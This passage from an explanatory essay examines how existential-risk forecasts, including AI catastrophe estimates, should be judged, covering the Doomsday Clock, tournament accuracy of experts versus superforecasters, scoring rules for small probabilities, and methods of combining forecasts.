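Nobody has defined how much risk a second on the Clock represents, so the move from 100 seconds to 85 could mean that the risk is 15% higher, twice as high, or higher by no particular amount. The past settings also look odd, since the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but at five minutes in 2007. Defenders reply that the crisis began and ended between two settings, and that the Clock reflects lasting conditions rather than the events of one fortnight. The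 Clock also need not be accurate to achieve its purpose. The psychologist Steven Pinker has noted that the magazine's founding editor wanted to preserve civilisation by scaring people into rationality.

The *Bulletin* last moved the Clock away from midnight in 2010. If the committee would probably have moved the hand forward or left it alone whatever happened, either decision is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The statement published with each setting is more useful because it names treaties, weapons and laws that a forecaster can look up.

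### Which forecasters have been right so far

Because superforecasters and experts disagree so much, it matters which group has the better record. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The AI results surprised almost everyone. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

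| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four results was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Because the results share one main cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, a combined ratio nearer 4 seems fairer than the 65 or so given by multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent. This is evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI would progress, which is different from their view of how dangerous it would be.

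Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the superforecasters' 2% for AI catastrophe takes no account of anything since. Their answers after the tournament suggest that correcting the mistake about progress would have a limited effect on that figure. The superforecasters who replied had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. On the assumption that general AI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, still below the 2% that the AI experts gave without that assumption.

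Experts did not do better everywhere. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology, the experts more so.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and in AI they happened to be right. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public but, on average, no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

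The institute also found that people who did well on the short-range questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-range risk, with correlations all close to zero.

In this tournament, the more accurate forecasters did not give lower estimates of risk. This rules out a popular argument for the superforecasters' low figures, that people with a record of accuracy should be believed over people without one. The opposite argument, for the higher figures, fails too, because the people least surprised by AI progress were not consistently right about everything else.

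Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-range questions despite this result. Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure a person's skill well, and a poor measure makes real correlations harder to detect. If 30% of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.16, which is only just detectable with 169 people. The result also doesn't justify treating every opinion as equally good, because the comparison left out the members of the public, who did much worse.

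Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, provides weak evidence for lower estimates. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1.8%, and that the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. Superforecasters did better on this measure mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They belong to a small community that has discussed forecasting for years, so their scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight into the future.

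One reader of the tournament announcement, however, observed that forecasters from the Samotsvety group and Metaculus, which had two of the strongest recent records, were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because it suited him.

### Why quiet years barely separate small probabilities

Waiting will not resolve the question soon, even if the forecasters keep careful records. The table shows the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

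| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores only about 0.0001 better than one who said 1%. One careless answer to a question about an election would outweigh that difference. A forecaster who gives every catastrophe a 0% chance gets a perfect score until one occurs, which is partly why the rule of predicting no change did so well in the tournament.

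If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% scores worse on average than a forecast of 1% by 0.009 squared, or about 0.00008. If the true chance is 50%, a forecast of 40% scores worse on average than a forecast of 50% by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Yet being wrong by a factor of ten about a catastrophe matters much more than saying 40% instead of 50%.

Another common rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It penalises the 0.1% forecast much more heavily if the event occurs, but it also barely distinguishes 0.1% from 1% if the event doesn't occur. That outcome is only 0.999/0.990, or 1.009, times as probable under the lower forecast. It would take about 250 independent questions, all without the event occurring, to favour 0.1% over 1% by ten to one.

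AI experts in the tournament gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.01%. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be only 1.003. That is almost no evidence that their forecast was better, though they may well claim to have been right.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in so many" instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be much less susceptible to this effect, since they had usually considered the question before or were used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be large. Karger points out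 that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%. A difference between 0.1% and 1% in two surveys may therefore come from the answer format, and a change over time is believable only if the wording stayed the same.

### Combining estimates that disagree

A forecaster who can't tell which group to trust may prefer to combine their forecasts. On the tournament's short-range questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But when probabilities are small, the method of combining forecasts can affect the estimate more than any news.

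Three common ways to combine forecasts are the median (the middle estimate), the mean (the ordinary average) and the geometric mean of odds. To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* forecasters, and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The first column of figures below gives their combined estimate under each method, and the other columns show how it changes if one person changes their mind.

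| Method | Original five estimates | The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | The highest rises from 25% to 50% | All five accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Mean | 6.3% | 6.3% | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

The most worried person's estimate accounts for four-fifths of the mean. That is appropriate if the forecaster thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right model of the world, because her own estimate should then equal the mean, by the law of total probability. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should often use the mean, since a one-in-five chance that the risk is 25% is enough reason to act. But one panellist who overreacts can nearly double the mean.

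The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness. A sceptic who adds a few zeros after the decimal point, perhaps without meaning much by them, cuts the result to about a quarter, and one who enters 0% cuts it to zero. The median is robust to extreme forecasts in both directions, which is probably why the institute uses it for the tournament and for AIRO. But it can stay the same when something important has changed, such as a minority of experts recently becoming very alarmed.

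The last column matters most for measuring change. All five people agree that the evidence doubles the odds. The median and the geometric mean of odds both reflect that doubling, but the odds implied by the mean rise by only 75%, because doubling the odds for the person at 25% raises that person's probability only to 40%. A forecaster who wants to know how far opinion has shifted since 2020 should therefore use one of the two methods that preserve the ratio, and apply it to the same people at both dates. The forecaster should also choose the method before looking at the numbers, because switching from the median to the mean would move the summary of these five estimates from 1% to 6.3% even if nobody had changed their estimate.
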